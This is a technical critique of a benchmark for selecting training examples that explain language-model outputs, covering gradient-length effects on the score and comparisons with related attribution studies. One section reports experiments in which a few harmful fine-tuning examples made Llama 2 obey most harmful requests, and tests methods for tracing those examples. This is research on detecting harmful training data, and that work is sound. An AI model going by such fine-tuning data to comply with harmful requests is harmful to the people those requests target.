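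*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a related kind of explanation, example attribution, which weights training examples so that the weighted sum of their labels equals the prediction. With labels of 1, 1 and 0, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a prediction of 0.8, and so do 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Matching a single number constrains the weights much less than matching a gradient with thousands of entries.

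### How gradient length enters the score

With a budget of one, the constraints leave no choice, since the only weight must be 1. The reconstruction is then the selected gradient exactly as it stands. If this gradient is r times as long as g, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the squared error divided by ‖g‖² is

1 + r² − 2rc

In this case, the formula shows how much of the score depends on direction and how much on length, though Schoenegger and Roth do not work through it.

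| Length relative to g | Same direction | Cosine 0.5 | Unrelated (cosine 0) | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 dB | +0.4 dB | −0.04 dB | −0.8 dB |
| 1 | no limit | 0 dB | −3.0 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 10 | −19.1 dB | −19.6 dB | −20.0 dB | −20.8 dB |

In the bottom row, the scores for a gradient pointing the same way as g and one pointing the opposite way differ by less than 2 dB. A training example whose gradient points in the right direction but is ten times too long scores −19.1 dB, far below the score of an unrelated example whose gradient is a tenth as long as g. Yet a small training step on the first example would lower the loss on the test instance, while a small step on the second would barely change it.

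This weakens the claim that relevance, as the score measures it, is necessary for a faithful explanation. The example with the long gradient may well have helped produce the output, but a score below 0 dB doesn't distinguish it from an example that had nothing to do with the output.

If every gradient had the same length as g, no selection could score below −6 dB. Non-negative weights that sum to one produce a weighted average of the selected gradients, which cannot be longer than the longest of them. The reconstruction would therefore be at most 2‖g‖ away from g, and the squared error would be at most 4‖g‖².

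The reported averages for top-ranked selections are far below that floor, with a minimum near −23 dB. A score of −23 dB requires a reconstruction at least about 13 times as long as the test gradient, and at least one of the selected gradients must be at least that long. Schoenegger and Roth normalised gradients before computing dot products, but the gradients used in the score evidently still differed in length, so an example selected for its direction can lower the score because its gradient is long.

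The score also ignores curvature, which influence functions account for. In the earlier example with test gradient (1, 1), curvature gave one training example four times the influence of the other, but either alone would score 3 dB. The ranking and the score therefore measure different things, so a selection can score poorly even if its influence estimates are accurate.

### Projection can miss the best weights

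With more than one example, a small weight can compensate to some extent for a long gradient, but projection often doesn't do this. Let g = (1, 0), and let the selected gradients be (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). Least squares gives weights of 0.1 and 0, which rebuild g exactly but sum to only 0.1. Projection adds 0.45 to each weight to make the sum 1, giving 0.55 and 0.45. The reconstruction is then (5.5, 0.045), which scores −13.1 dB.

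Weights of about 0.1 and 0.9 also satisfy both constraints. They give the long gradient the small weight it needs and put the rest on the short one, where it adds little error. Their score is +20.9 dB, with a squared error about 2,500 times smaller.

The difference comes from where each procedure measures distance. For any weights t, the squared error is

‖g − At‖² = ‖g − At*‖² + (t − t*)ᵀAᵀA(t − t*)

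The first part is the same for all t, so minimising the error means minimising the second part, in which AᵀA makes a change in an example's weight count for more when its gradient is longer. Projection instead minimises (t − t*)ᵀ(t − t*), which counts a change of 0.45 equally for every example. The two procedures always give the same result if the selected gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, because AᵀA is then a multiple of the identity.

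When the selected gradients are unrelated to g or much longer than it, the least-squares weights are usually close to zero. Projection then adds the same amount to each, making them all roughly 1/k, so the reconstruction is close to a plain average of the selected gradients, whichever ones they are. The preliminary experiments are consistent with this. After projection, 99% of the weights were above zero, compared with only 35% when the team fitted non-negative weights without the sum-to-one constraint. This suggests that projection gives weight to many examples that do not improve the reconstruction.

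Averaging also gives irrelevant examples a higher score when they are diverse. Suppose all ten examples in a selection have gradients unrelated to g and ten times as long. If the ten gradients are identical, their average is ten times as long as g, and the selection scores −20.0 dB. If they are all at right angles to one another, their average is only about 3.2 times as long as g, and the selection scores −10.4 dB. When a coverage rule that works on gradients improves a negative score, some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging rather than from better examples.

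The number of examples affects the score for the same reason. Unrelated gradients of the same length as g, all at right angles to one another, score −3.0 dB with a budget of 1, −0.4 dB with a budget of 10 and −0.2 dB with a budget of 25. A score that rises with the budget is therefore not enough to show that the added examples are useful.

### Would other constraints give the same ranking?

Schoenegger and Roth chose projection because it is simple and keeps an exact formula for the weights. They tried several alternatives, including unconstrained least squares, a version without the sum-to-one constraint, and one that favoured using fewer examples. They report that the final rankings did not differ substantially in preliminary experiments, but the accompanying table describes the weights, not the rankings.

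The choice can matter a great deal for a single selection. In each row below, the test gradient is (1, 0).

| Selected gradients | No constraints | Non-negative, any total | Non-negative, sum to one, best weights | Non-negative, sum to one, by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) | no limit | no limit | +20.9 dB | −13.1 dB |
| (0, 0.1) twice | 0 dB | 0 dB | −0.04 dB | −0.04 dB |
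| (0.1, 1) and (0, 1) | no limit | 0.04 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| (−1, 0) twice | no limit | 0 dB | −6.0 dB | −6.0 dB |

Only projection ranks the first selection last, even though that selection contains a gradient in exactly the right direction. It ranks the second selection first, even though that selection has nothing in common with the test gradient. Without constraints on the weights, the fourth selection would get a perfect score even though training on its examples would push the model away from the output. This is a good reason to keep the weights non-negative.

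Of the four versions, the one that allows any non-negative weights, whatever their sum, seems the most useful for explanation. It scores 0 dB when no selected gradient has a positive dot product with g, and above 0 dB otherwise. Rescaling a selected gradient changes its weight but not the score. These invented cases can't show how often real selections change rank, and differences this large might average out over 1,000 test instances.

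Even if the rankings stayed the same, two of the alternatives would rule out scores below 0 dB. An exact fit with unconstrained least squares, or with non-negative weights of any total, can never do worse than the zero reconstruction. Whether a selection falls below 0 dB therefore depends on the sum-to-one constraint, but it might score below a random selection even without that constraint. If top-ranked selections also scored below random ones with non-negative weights of any total, gradient length could not be the reason.

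## When do top-ranked examples score worse than random ones?

In Schoenegger and Roth's benchmark, the top examples from two gradient-based rankings scored far below randomly chosen examples, while the top documents from a text search scored far above both. The pattern holds for all three models in the study, but much of it may come from how the score treats long gradients.

### How the benchmark works

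Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small base models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 (about a billion parameters each) and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion), for a single pass over Tülu 3, an open collection of roughly 866,000 prompts and answers that teach a model to follow instructions. They drew a random tenth of the collection, about 86,600 examples, as the candidates for explanations, plus 1,000 test instances. For each test instance, they ranked the candidates with DataInf, LESS and BM25, applied the selection strategies at budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples, and scored the results. They scored the BM25 selections on the same gradients as the DataInf ones, so a high score for a BM25 selection means that the gradients match, not just the words.

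Schoenegger and Roth state in *Responsible NLP Checklist* that the random score is the mean of five random selections and that every other strategy is deterministic. The published scores have no error bars, but a gap of 20 dB is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of a few hundredths of a decibel are not meaningful.

The models had probably seen the test instances during tuning. The paper describes these instances only as separate from the 86,600 candidates, but the models trained on the full collection, which apparently included the test instances. If so, the training example most relevant to each output, the same prompt with its reference answer, can never be selected because it is not among the candidates. Training on a test instance also shortens its gradient, which makes every other gradient longer relative to it, although one pass of LoRA training may not shorten it much.

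About 90% of the tuning data is missing from the candidates too. On average, only one of the ten most influential tuning examples for an output would be among the candidates, and about a third of the time none would. The benchmark can therefore compare ways of selecting from a sample, but it can't show how good the best explanation from the full data would be.

### The scores for ten examples

The table gives the scores in decibels at a budget of ten. AIDE, DIVINE and the two coverage-based methods all start from the most influential examples, which for BM25 are the ones with the most word overlap.

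| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| Most harmful | −22.50 | −21.79 | – |
| Most helpful | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | +22.08 |
| Balanced (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 | −20.21 | +30.00 |
| Coverage only (λ = 1) | −19.54 | −19.28 | +15.50 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | +23.77 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

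Decibels compress these differences, so it helps to convert the values back into squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the test gradient.

| Selection | Squared error |
|---|---|
| DataInf, most influential | 194 |
| DataInf, balanced | 106 |
| DataInf, coverage only | 90 |
| DataInf, DIVINE | 54 |
| Random | 1.8 |
| DataInf, least influential | 1.03 |
| All-zero reconstruction | 1 |
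| BM25, most influential | 0.006 |
| BM25, balanced | 0.001 |

With DataInf and LESS, the balanced strategy beats top-ranked selection but still does much worse than random selection. The abstract by Schoenegger and Roth claims an improvement only over "naively selecting the highest-ranking examples", but readers could easily miss this because it introduces the balanced strategy as a response to the finding that common strategies often do worse than random. The best coverage-based selection from the top of a DataInf ranking, which used the most helpful examples and λ = 1, scored −18.23 dB, more than 15 dB below random. Coverage-based selections beat random only when they started from the least influential examples, and those scored −0.13 dB, almost the same as taking the bottom of the ranking directly.

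For DataInf, DIVINE scored about 3 dB higher than the balanced strategy. Most of this lead came from OLMo 2, where DIVINE scored −15.48 dB and coverage alone scored −22.22 dB. On Qwen 2.5, coverage alone did slightly better than DIVINE.

With BM25, the balanced strategy cut the squared error to about a sixth of that of top-ranked selection. λ hardly mattered between 0.25 and 0.75, where all three scores fell between 29.4 and 30.0 dB. Coverage alone did worse than top-ranked selection because it ignored how many words the documents shared with the test instance.

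### Across models and budgets

Top-ranked selections scored worse than random ones on every model. With DataInf, the most influential examples scored −28.72 dB on OLMo 2, −24.48 dB on Qwen 2.5 and −19.76 dB on Llama 3.2, while random selections scored between −2.99 and −2.37 dB. The gap was largest on OLMo 2, where the squared error of the top-ranked selection was about eight times that on Llama 3.2.

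The combined figures are plain averages of the three models' ratios, converted to decibels after averaging, which gives extra weight to high scores. For the balanced BM25 selections, Qwen 2.5 scored 34.30 dB and accounts for about 90% of the average. Without it, the other two models would average about 22 dB, which is still very high.

The published aggregates over the four budgets appear to be areas under the curve that Schoenegger and Roth never divided by the curve's width. If so, their no-information level is about 13.8 dB. The least influential examples are consistent with this reading, because a constant score of −0.14 dB from a budget of 1 to a budget of 25 would give an area of 13.66 dB, exactly the published value. We can subtract 13.8 from each aggregate to get an average score comparable with the table above.

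| Selection | Published aggregate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf, most influential | −8.87 | −22.7 |
| DataInf, coverage only | −5.38 | −19.2 |
| Random | 10.95 | −2.9 |
| DataInf, least influential | 13.66 | −0.1 |
| BM25, most influential | 38.16 | 24.4 |
| BM25, balanced | 42.73 | 28.9 |

The order is the same as at a budget of ten.

### Does a small effect make a good explanation?

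Schoenegger and Roth explain the success of the least influential examples by arguing that removing them should disturb the original prediction less than removing any others. They therefore regard these examples as more supportive of the prediction. They consider this desirable in an explanation meant to show supporting examples, but not in one meant to show what would change the output.

The flaw in this argument is that an example can leave a prediction unchanged without supporting it. Removing a soup recipe from the training data would barely affect an answer about wildfires, but the recipe doesn't help to explain the answer. The score has the same problem near zero. Ten examples with no gradient would score higher than every selection that the benchmark made from DataInf and LESS rankings. The least influential examples score −0.14 dB, which is close to the zero that those ten would get.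 They contain almost no information about the output, and they rank first only because the other selections made the reconstruction worse.

The BM25 column has a similar oddity. The documents that share the fewest words with the test instance scored −1.01 dB, better than random. We wouldn't expect them to be more relevant than random documents. A more likely reason is that their combined gradient was shorter and so did less damage.

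### Long gradients

A score of −22.87 dB implies that the combined gradient of DataInf's most influential examples is at least 13 times as long as the test gradient. Random selections provide an estimate of a typical gradient's length. Suppose that ten random gradients are equally long, equally weighted, and unrelated to the test gradient and to one another. A squared error of 1.8 then implies that each is about 2.8 times as long as the test gradient. The same assumptions predict an aggregate of 11.2 dB over the four budgets, close to the published 10.95. Random selections therefore behave much like averages of unrelated gradients, and they score better than top-ranked ones at least partly because their gradients are shorter.

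Even typical training gradients are longer than test gradients, which makes sense if the test gradients were measured on the models' own outputs. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own output than to text from another source, such as the training set, and a higher probability tends to mean a shorter gradient.

A top-ranked selection must score worse than random ones if its combined gradient is too long. Even if that gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient, the squared error is (r − 1)², where r is its length divided by the test gradient's. At a budget of ten, this exceeds the random selections' 1.8 once r is above about 2.3.

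At 13 times the test gradient's length, direction hardly affects the score. A cosine of 0.5 gives −22.0 dB and a cosine of −0.5 gives −22.6 dB. The measured scores for LESS are also close, at −21.81 dB for the most helpful examples and −21.79 dB for the most harmful. If the rankings are accurate, these two selections should have opposite effects on the output, but the benchmark scores them as almost equally poor explanations.

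Gradient length might also explain the gains from coverage. Coverage alone reduces the squared error from 194 to 90, which corresponds to shortening the combined gradient by about a third. Averaging more varied gradients could shorten it this much without the examples being any more relevant. However, coverage also appears to help with a budget of one example, where there is nothing to average. In that case, it may help by choosing an example with a shorter gradient or a better direction.

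Gradients were normalised before ranking, which should have removed any advantage for long ones and so seems to count against the length explanation. But the top-ranked gradients were still very long, and the least influential ones seem to have been short. If the least influential gradients were at right angles to the test gradient, their combined gradient was less than a fifth as long as the test gradient. The least influential selections from DataInf and LESS also scored within 0.01 dB of each other on each model, which would be unsurprising if both methods had picked much the same examples with tiny gradients. Either normalisation did not completely remove the effect of length, or examples with long gradients also tend to have larger cosines with the test gradient, whether positive or negative. We can't tell which from the published scores.

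The result depends on the sum-to-one rule, at least in the simplest case. With a budget of one and a weight that can be any non-negative number, the squared error is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two gradients (or 1 if c is negative). The example with the highest cosine then gets the best possible score, so a method that ranked by this cosine could never do worse than random. Its least influential example could not win unless every candidate had a cosine of zero or less. If LESS ranks by the same gradients that the score uses, the stable rankings reported under other constraints cannot extend to its most helpful examples at a budget of one.

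### Weak influence estimates

Alternatively, DataInf and LESS may have failed to identify the examples that influenced the outputs. Schoenegger and Roth did not check the estimates by retraining, and they say they cannot determine from their experiments whether low faithfulness or something else caused the low scores. Results from Hinterleitner and colleagues suggest that random projection may also have discarded some of the information the estimates needed.

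The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove particular behaviours from OLMo models by filtering their instruction-tuning data and training again. The attribution methods used to select documents included text ratings by language models, probes of the model's internal activity, and EKFAC, a gradient-based approximation to influence functions. None did better than removing random documents for most of the behaviours tested. For example, the model still told users that their feelings are valid after the 10% of documents that the methods selected were removed, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The behaviours tested were broad habits that many documents could have taught, so a method might fail here and still find the source of a single answer.

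Poor estimates alone would not produce the scores in the table. If a ranking were pure noise, its top ten would be random examples, which score about −2.57 dB. A ranking that scores −22.87 dB must systematically favour examples with some property that the score penalises, and long gradients are the obvious candidate. Poor estimates could still explain why the selections contain so few good matches to offset the penalty.

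Schoenegger and Roth also point out that an example can lower the loss on a test instance by contrast, without resembling it. This explains why a text search and an influence method might choose different documents. But the score compares gradients, and if a small training step on a contrasting example lowers the test loss, the example's gradient must point partly the same way as the test gradient. The example should therefore get some credit, unless its length cancels that out.

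### Were there relevant examples to find?

The authors also suggest that the candidates contained too few relevant examples. Instruction-tuning data may have little redundancy, in which case no method could have made a good selection.

The BM25 scores are strong evidence against this. Schoenegger and Roth take them to show that relevant examples exist "at least in terms of token overlap", but the evidence is stronger than that. Because the score was computed from these documents' gradients, the candidates must have included documents whose gradients closely match some test gradients. These documents may still have had little effect during training. As Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge, if the model had already learned the same material from other examples, another copy would have changed it very little.

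These high scores are hard to reconcile with the low scores of top-ranked examples, and the paper does not address the conflict. A single document needs a cosine of at least 0.997 with the test gradient to reach +22 dB. Any method that ranks by gradient similarity should put such a document first, which would give its selection a high score. Yet the examples LESS ranked most helpful scored −21.81 dB. LESS and DataInf transform gradients before comparing them, which may move the best matches down the ranking, but it would be surprising if near-perfect matches fell out of the top ten.

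How the authors averaged the scores may be part of the answer. Under their formula, a few bad reconstructions can ruin a combined score, so +22 dB would mean that BM25 found excellent matches for nearly all of the 1,000 test instances, which is hard to believe of a search for shared words. If the authors instead averaged a separate ratio for each test instance, as they did across models, a few near-copies could produce the same figure. Ten test instances with scores of about 42 dB would raise the average to +22 dB even if the other 990 scored 0 dB. In that case BM25 would be good at finding near-copies where they exist, but its typical selection might be no better than an empty one.

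Averaging in this way would not fully resolve the difficulty, because LESS and DataInf would still have to miss almost all of the near-copies. An easy test would be to look up where BM25's best documents appear in the LESS and DataInf rankings. If they rank near the top under cosine similarity but thousands of places lower under LESS or DataInf, the estimates are at fault. If they also rank near the top under both LESS and DataInf, something must have gone wrong between the ranking and the score. The median score across test instances would also show whether BM25's advantage is typical or comes from a few near-duplicates.

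## Do other tests support the score and the finding?

The selection relevance score involves no training, so one way to check it is to train on the selected examples and see how the output changes. Schoenegger and Roth did this for their own selections. Other teams have compared influence rankings with simpler methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Simple methods tend to be better at finding examples that resemble an output, while gradient-based methods are often better at finding those that change it.

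### One training step

For each selection, Schoenegger and Roth train the fine-tuned model for one more step on the selected examples. They also train a separate copy of the fine-tuned model for one step on an equal number of random examples. Prediction support is the log-probability of the model's original output after the step on the selected examples, minus its log-probability after the step on the random ones. A positive value means that the selection made the output more likely than random examples did. A second measure, prediction shift, compares how far the two steps move the model's whole predicted distribution, regardless of direction.

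The first sanity check was to train on the test instance itself. This raised the likelihood of the output more than training on a random example did in 98.49% of cases, and moved the distribution further in 96.28%. One training step is therefore enough to detect the most relevant example possible, but real selections are much harder to tell apart.

Across all real selections, the score had almost no rank correlation with support (0.09) or shift (0.07). Among selections that scored above 0 dB, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.37. Schoenegger and Roth expected this difference, because training on an unrelated selection should have no consistent effect on the output.

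There is also a geometric reason to treat 0 dB as a threshold. A score above 0 dB means that ‖g − At‖² is smaller than ‖g‖², where g is the test gradient and At is the reconstruction. Expanding the square gives

2gᵀ(At) > ‖At‖²

The right-hand side is never negative, so At must point partly in the same direction as g. A small enough step on the selected examples, weighted by t, would then lower the loss on the test instance. The actual check weights the examples equally, so this holds only approximately for budgets above one. A positive score is thus a reasonable sign of support. A score below 0 dB, however, can result from gradient length alone, so the negative scores behind the finding about top-ranked selections are not a sign that support is missing.

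### Text search produces the correlation

The pooled correlations combine three ranking methods that behave very differently. Schoenegger and Roth's appendix reports figures for each method and model separately, and the table shows the range across the three models.

| Ranking | Support, above 0 dB | Shift, above 0 dB | Support, all selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
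| DataInf | −0.42 to −0.06 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| LESS | −0.38 to −0.06 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Pooled | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Above 0 dB, higher scores went with more support only for BM25. For DataInf and LESS, the score correlated negatively with support on every model and positively with shift, so higher-scoring selections moved the model's predictions further but, if anything, supported the original output less. On OLMo 2, where both patterns were strongest, DataInf's correlations were −0.42 with support and 0.66 with shift.

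The pooled correlation of 0.58 is higher than any of the nine correlations it combines, which can happen when groups differ in their averages. If BM25 selections have high scores and strong support, and the few gradient-based selections above 0 dB have low scores and weak support, then the pooled data slope upwards even though the slope within the second group is negative. Part of the correlation probably reflects the difference between text search and the other two methods. Schoenegger and Roth's rule that a selection supports the output if it scores above 0 dB may also largely separate BM25 selections from the rest.

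In their abstract, Schoenegger and Roth present these experiments as confirmation that the score can predict whether a selection supports or undermines a prediction. This claim is fair for selections made by text search, where the correlation is moderate and consistent across models. The experiments do not establish it for selections made from influence rankings, which are the selections that needed the score. Schoenegger and Roth treat neither the score nor the fine-tuning measures as ground truth, and they say the check does not test faithfulness.

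The check also can't show whether a selection is redundant. One small training step on several examples has roughly the average of their separate effects, so five copies of the best example would get the highest possible support. Testing whether a selection is representative would require training for longer or having someone read the examples.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Several other teams have compared gradient-based rankings with text search, and the largest comparison used a similar one-step test. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages. They then searched for the passages behind about 5,400 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Their method, TrackStar, measures the cosine similarity between gradients, corrected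 for curvature and for components that all the questions share.

They scored each method's results in two ways. The first score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 corresponds to second place. For the second, they trained the finished model for one step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer. They ran both tests on a collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and on the full web training data.

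| Method | Wikipedia, rank | Wikipedia, effect | Web, rank | Web, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, less than TrackStar's top ten passages did.

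Many of TrackStar's passages seem to support the model's answer indirectly. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which the model could use to guess Dutch. Other passages were plainly noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics that ranked first for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit. A reader who expected to see the fact itself would reject both kinds of passage, but only the noise would be a bad explanation.

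The choice between BM25 and influence therefore depends on what the examples are for. Chang and colleagues' test is also the closest outside test of Schoenegger and Roth's finding, because it measures the effect of a small top-ranked selection, and its result favours gradients. However, the test suits TrackStar, because gradient similarity is designed to predict the effect of one training step. The test also does not penalise redundancy, because each passage gets a separate training step. Chang and colleagues compare the methods with one another, not with random passages. For most facts the target was also the model's own answer, but for 1,592 of them the model had answered wrongly.

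Without normalising the gradients, the top ten web passages had almost no effect (0.04%), because the method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Dividing by gradient length raised the effect to 1.95%. Schoenegger and Roth also normalised the gradients, so their rankings had the same advantage.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods. They argue that earlier tests of fact tracing favoured word matching because the supporting passages shared words with the question and answer. To remove this advantage, they took half of the training examples about each of 20 entities and replaced the entity with another, such as Microsoft with Google. They then fine-tuned models on the altered data and traced the answers that showed a model had learned a false fact.

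BM25 then did worse than most of the other methods. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it put 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 63% for gradient cosine and 49% for LESS. On the measure of how high the first relevant example ranks, BM25 scored 0.83, gradient cosine 0.97 and LESS 0.99. A simple baseline that compares the model's internal representations of two texts matched gradient cosine on both measures. The unnormalised gradient dot product did worse than BM25, at 23% and 0.30. So replacing BM25 with gradient cosine or LESS helps on this task, but comparing internal representations takes less compute and may help just as much.

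### Finding the examples that made a model unsafe

The correct answer in a test is better established when training has already shown which group of examples is responsible. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 230 ordinary examples with 20 in which harmful instructions were followed. Fine-tuning on such a mixture raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 obeyed from 0.24% to 90.48%. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group had caused the change.

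The team then checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was one of the 20. A random pick would succeed 8% of the time.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 96.0% |

On Llama 2, the dot product did far worse than a random pick, and DataInf did about as well as a random pick. Among tests where the responsible group is known, this result is the closest to Schoenegger and Roth's finding. It supports the view that the influence estimates are sometimes at fault, because the test doesn't involve gradient reconstruction.

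Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, when a damping constant is added to the Hessian of a large model, its inverse can be close to a multiple of the identity, so correcting for curvature has little effect. Second, gradients may be unreliable because nobody can tell whether fine-tuning has converged. Third, parameter changes may be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on ordinary data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This third argument is weak as it stands, because two changes of the same size can have different directions, and influence depends on direction.

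They do not mention gradient length as a cause, but their formulas use plain dot products. Hanawa and colleagues had already found that the dot product selects examples with unusually long gradients, so normalising might have improved some of these results. Representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but on Mistral its top 20 contained only about three of the 20 harmful examples, which is too few for a display of ten or twenty examples.

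Jiao and colleagues ran a similar search for fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. They scored the whole ranking by average precision, where 1 means every unsafe example comes first and a random ranking gets about 0.01. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, representation similarity scored 0.989 and LESS scored 0.627. When they added examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372, because neither method reliably separated the refusals from the unsafe answers, which were similar in style.

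The ranking changed when they removed each method's top 30 examples, retrained, and counted how often the new model gave answers of the worst severity. Removing the examples chosen by LESS led to fewer such answers than removing those chosen by representation similarity, in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of unsafe data. The rates for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

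| Unsafe data | Nothing removed | Representation similarity's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed | No unsafe data from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| XSTest | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

Representation similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing 30 of them helped less than removing the 30 that LESS chose. In the experiment on 50 facts from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, BM25 was also better at finding labelled examples than at selecting examples that changed a retrained model.

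However, the individual figures are noisy. Removing the examples LESS chose from the ToxicChat mixture produced a safer model than never including any unsafe data, and in one case, removing 30 suspected unsafe examples from the JailbreakBench mixture made the model less safe. The tests also didn't include removing 30 random examples as a comparison. The agreement across nine combinations is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

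Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method ranked highest for a set of validation questions. In two of three tasks, classifying emotions and transforming sentences, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by gradients. In the third, simple arithmetic, the examples chosen by every method worked about as well as the full training set.

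### Gradients of a model's own answers

An explanation of an output has to start from text that the model wrote, and the gradients of such text seem to carry less usable information. Hinterleitner and colleagues tested this with 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. In one version of the test, another model paraphrased both the prompt and the answer. In the other, it paraphrased only the prompt, and the OLMo model wrote a new answer. In both versions, they compared gradients to find the original example among five candidates with similar wording.

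The full gradient picked the right example 99.3% of the time with paraphrased answers, but only 21.8% of the time with the model's own answers, barely above the 20% expected by chance. A random projection closely reproduces the full gradient's similarities, so it has the same weakness. Using only the gradients of a small set of model components raised accuracy to about 36%. That figure may be too high, because the team apparently chose the components by their accuracy on the same examples.

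A low score is ambiguous because this test measures similarity, and the original example may not have been the main influence on the model's new answer. But Jiao and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in their search for unsafe data, where the right answers were known. When they used LESS, a gradient-based ranking method, to trace reference answers with a 1-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.000 on JailbreakBench and 0.724 on XSTest. When they traced the model's own unsafe answers, it scored 0.002 and 0.006, no better than chance.

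Both results matter for the selection relevance score as well as the rankings, because even an accurate reconstruction of the output's gradient is a poor guide to the relevant training data if the gradient itself is.

### Comparisons with random examples

Most of these tests compare one method with another, but the disputed finding is that top-ranked examples do worse than random ones. Jiao and colleagues provide one direct comparison, using the same fine-tuning collection, Tülu 3. They ranked examples by relevance to a benchmark, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the highest-ranked ones, and measured accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

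| Training examples | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random sets | 59.4 to 60.9 | 59.1 to 60.1 | 65.3 to 66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS did no better than random selection, and gradient cosine did slightly worse on two of three benchmarks. These results agree in direction with Schoenegger and Roth's, but the gaps are only one or two points, far smaller than a hundredfold difference in reconstruction error. BM25 did not have the large advantage it had in their benchmark, and it came last on BBH. However, these training sets were chosen for a whole benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about five examples chosen to explain one answer.

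Schoenegger and Roth's fine-tuning check comes closer, because it compares small selections with random ones for each output. They report that support was centred around zero when the score was low. Taken at face value, this result means that the selections that scored far below random ones supported the output about as well as random ones did. That would weaken the finding from "worse than random" to "no better than random".

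Even this reading may underrate the influence rankings. The low-scoring selections include both the most helpful and the most harmful examples. If the rankings were accurate, the helpful selections would have positive support and the harmful ones negative support, so their combined support could still be centred around zero. Plotting support against the score can't separate the two kinds because their scores are nearly the same. Averaging support for each strategy would separate them, and Schoenegger and Roth's existing fine-tuning runs contain the data to do this.

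## Do people understand a model better from well-chosen examples?

Schoenegger and Roth did not run a user study, so their results don't show whether a reader learns more about a model from a selection that scores 30 dB than from one that scores −20 dB. Finding out would require showing different selections to different people and then testing what they know about the model. In most of the available studies, researchers instead asked people what they wanted or whether they liked what they saw, and the best experiment on the choice of examples used photographs rather than text.

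### What practitioners ask for

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six developers and four end users of machine-learning systems in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous driving. None of the participants knew about methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, so the interviewers described the idea and asked which training examples would interest them.

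The answers depended on the person's job. Developers mentioned mislabelled items, unusual items, and items close to or far from the model's decision boundary. Chatbot users wanted examples that added information about their request or taught them to ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust the model, but said there was rarely time to look at training data. These answers fit Barshan and colleagues' view that the right treatment of outliers depends on the user. One developer doubted that any single example from a large dataset would be informative, and preferred information at the "collection level".

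*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of 31 developers on how many examples they would want. The developers imagined debugging two products, an app that had misidentified a bird and a credit-scoring app that had made a wrong prediction. A mock-up of a debugging tool let them choose between one and ten training examples. They could also choose whether the tool ranked examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels, or giving them ten times the weight.

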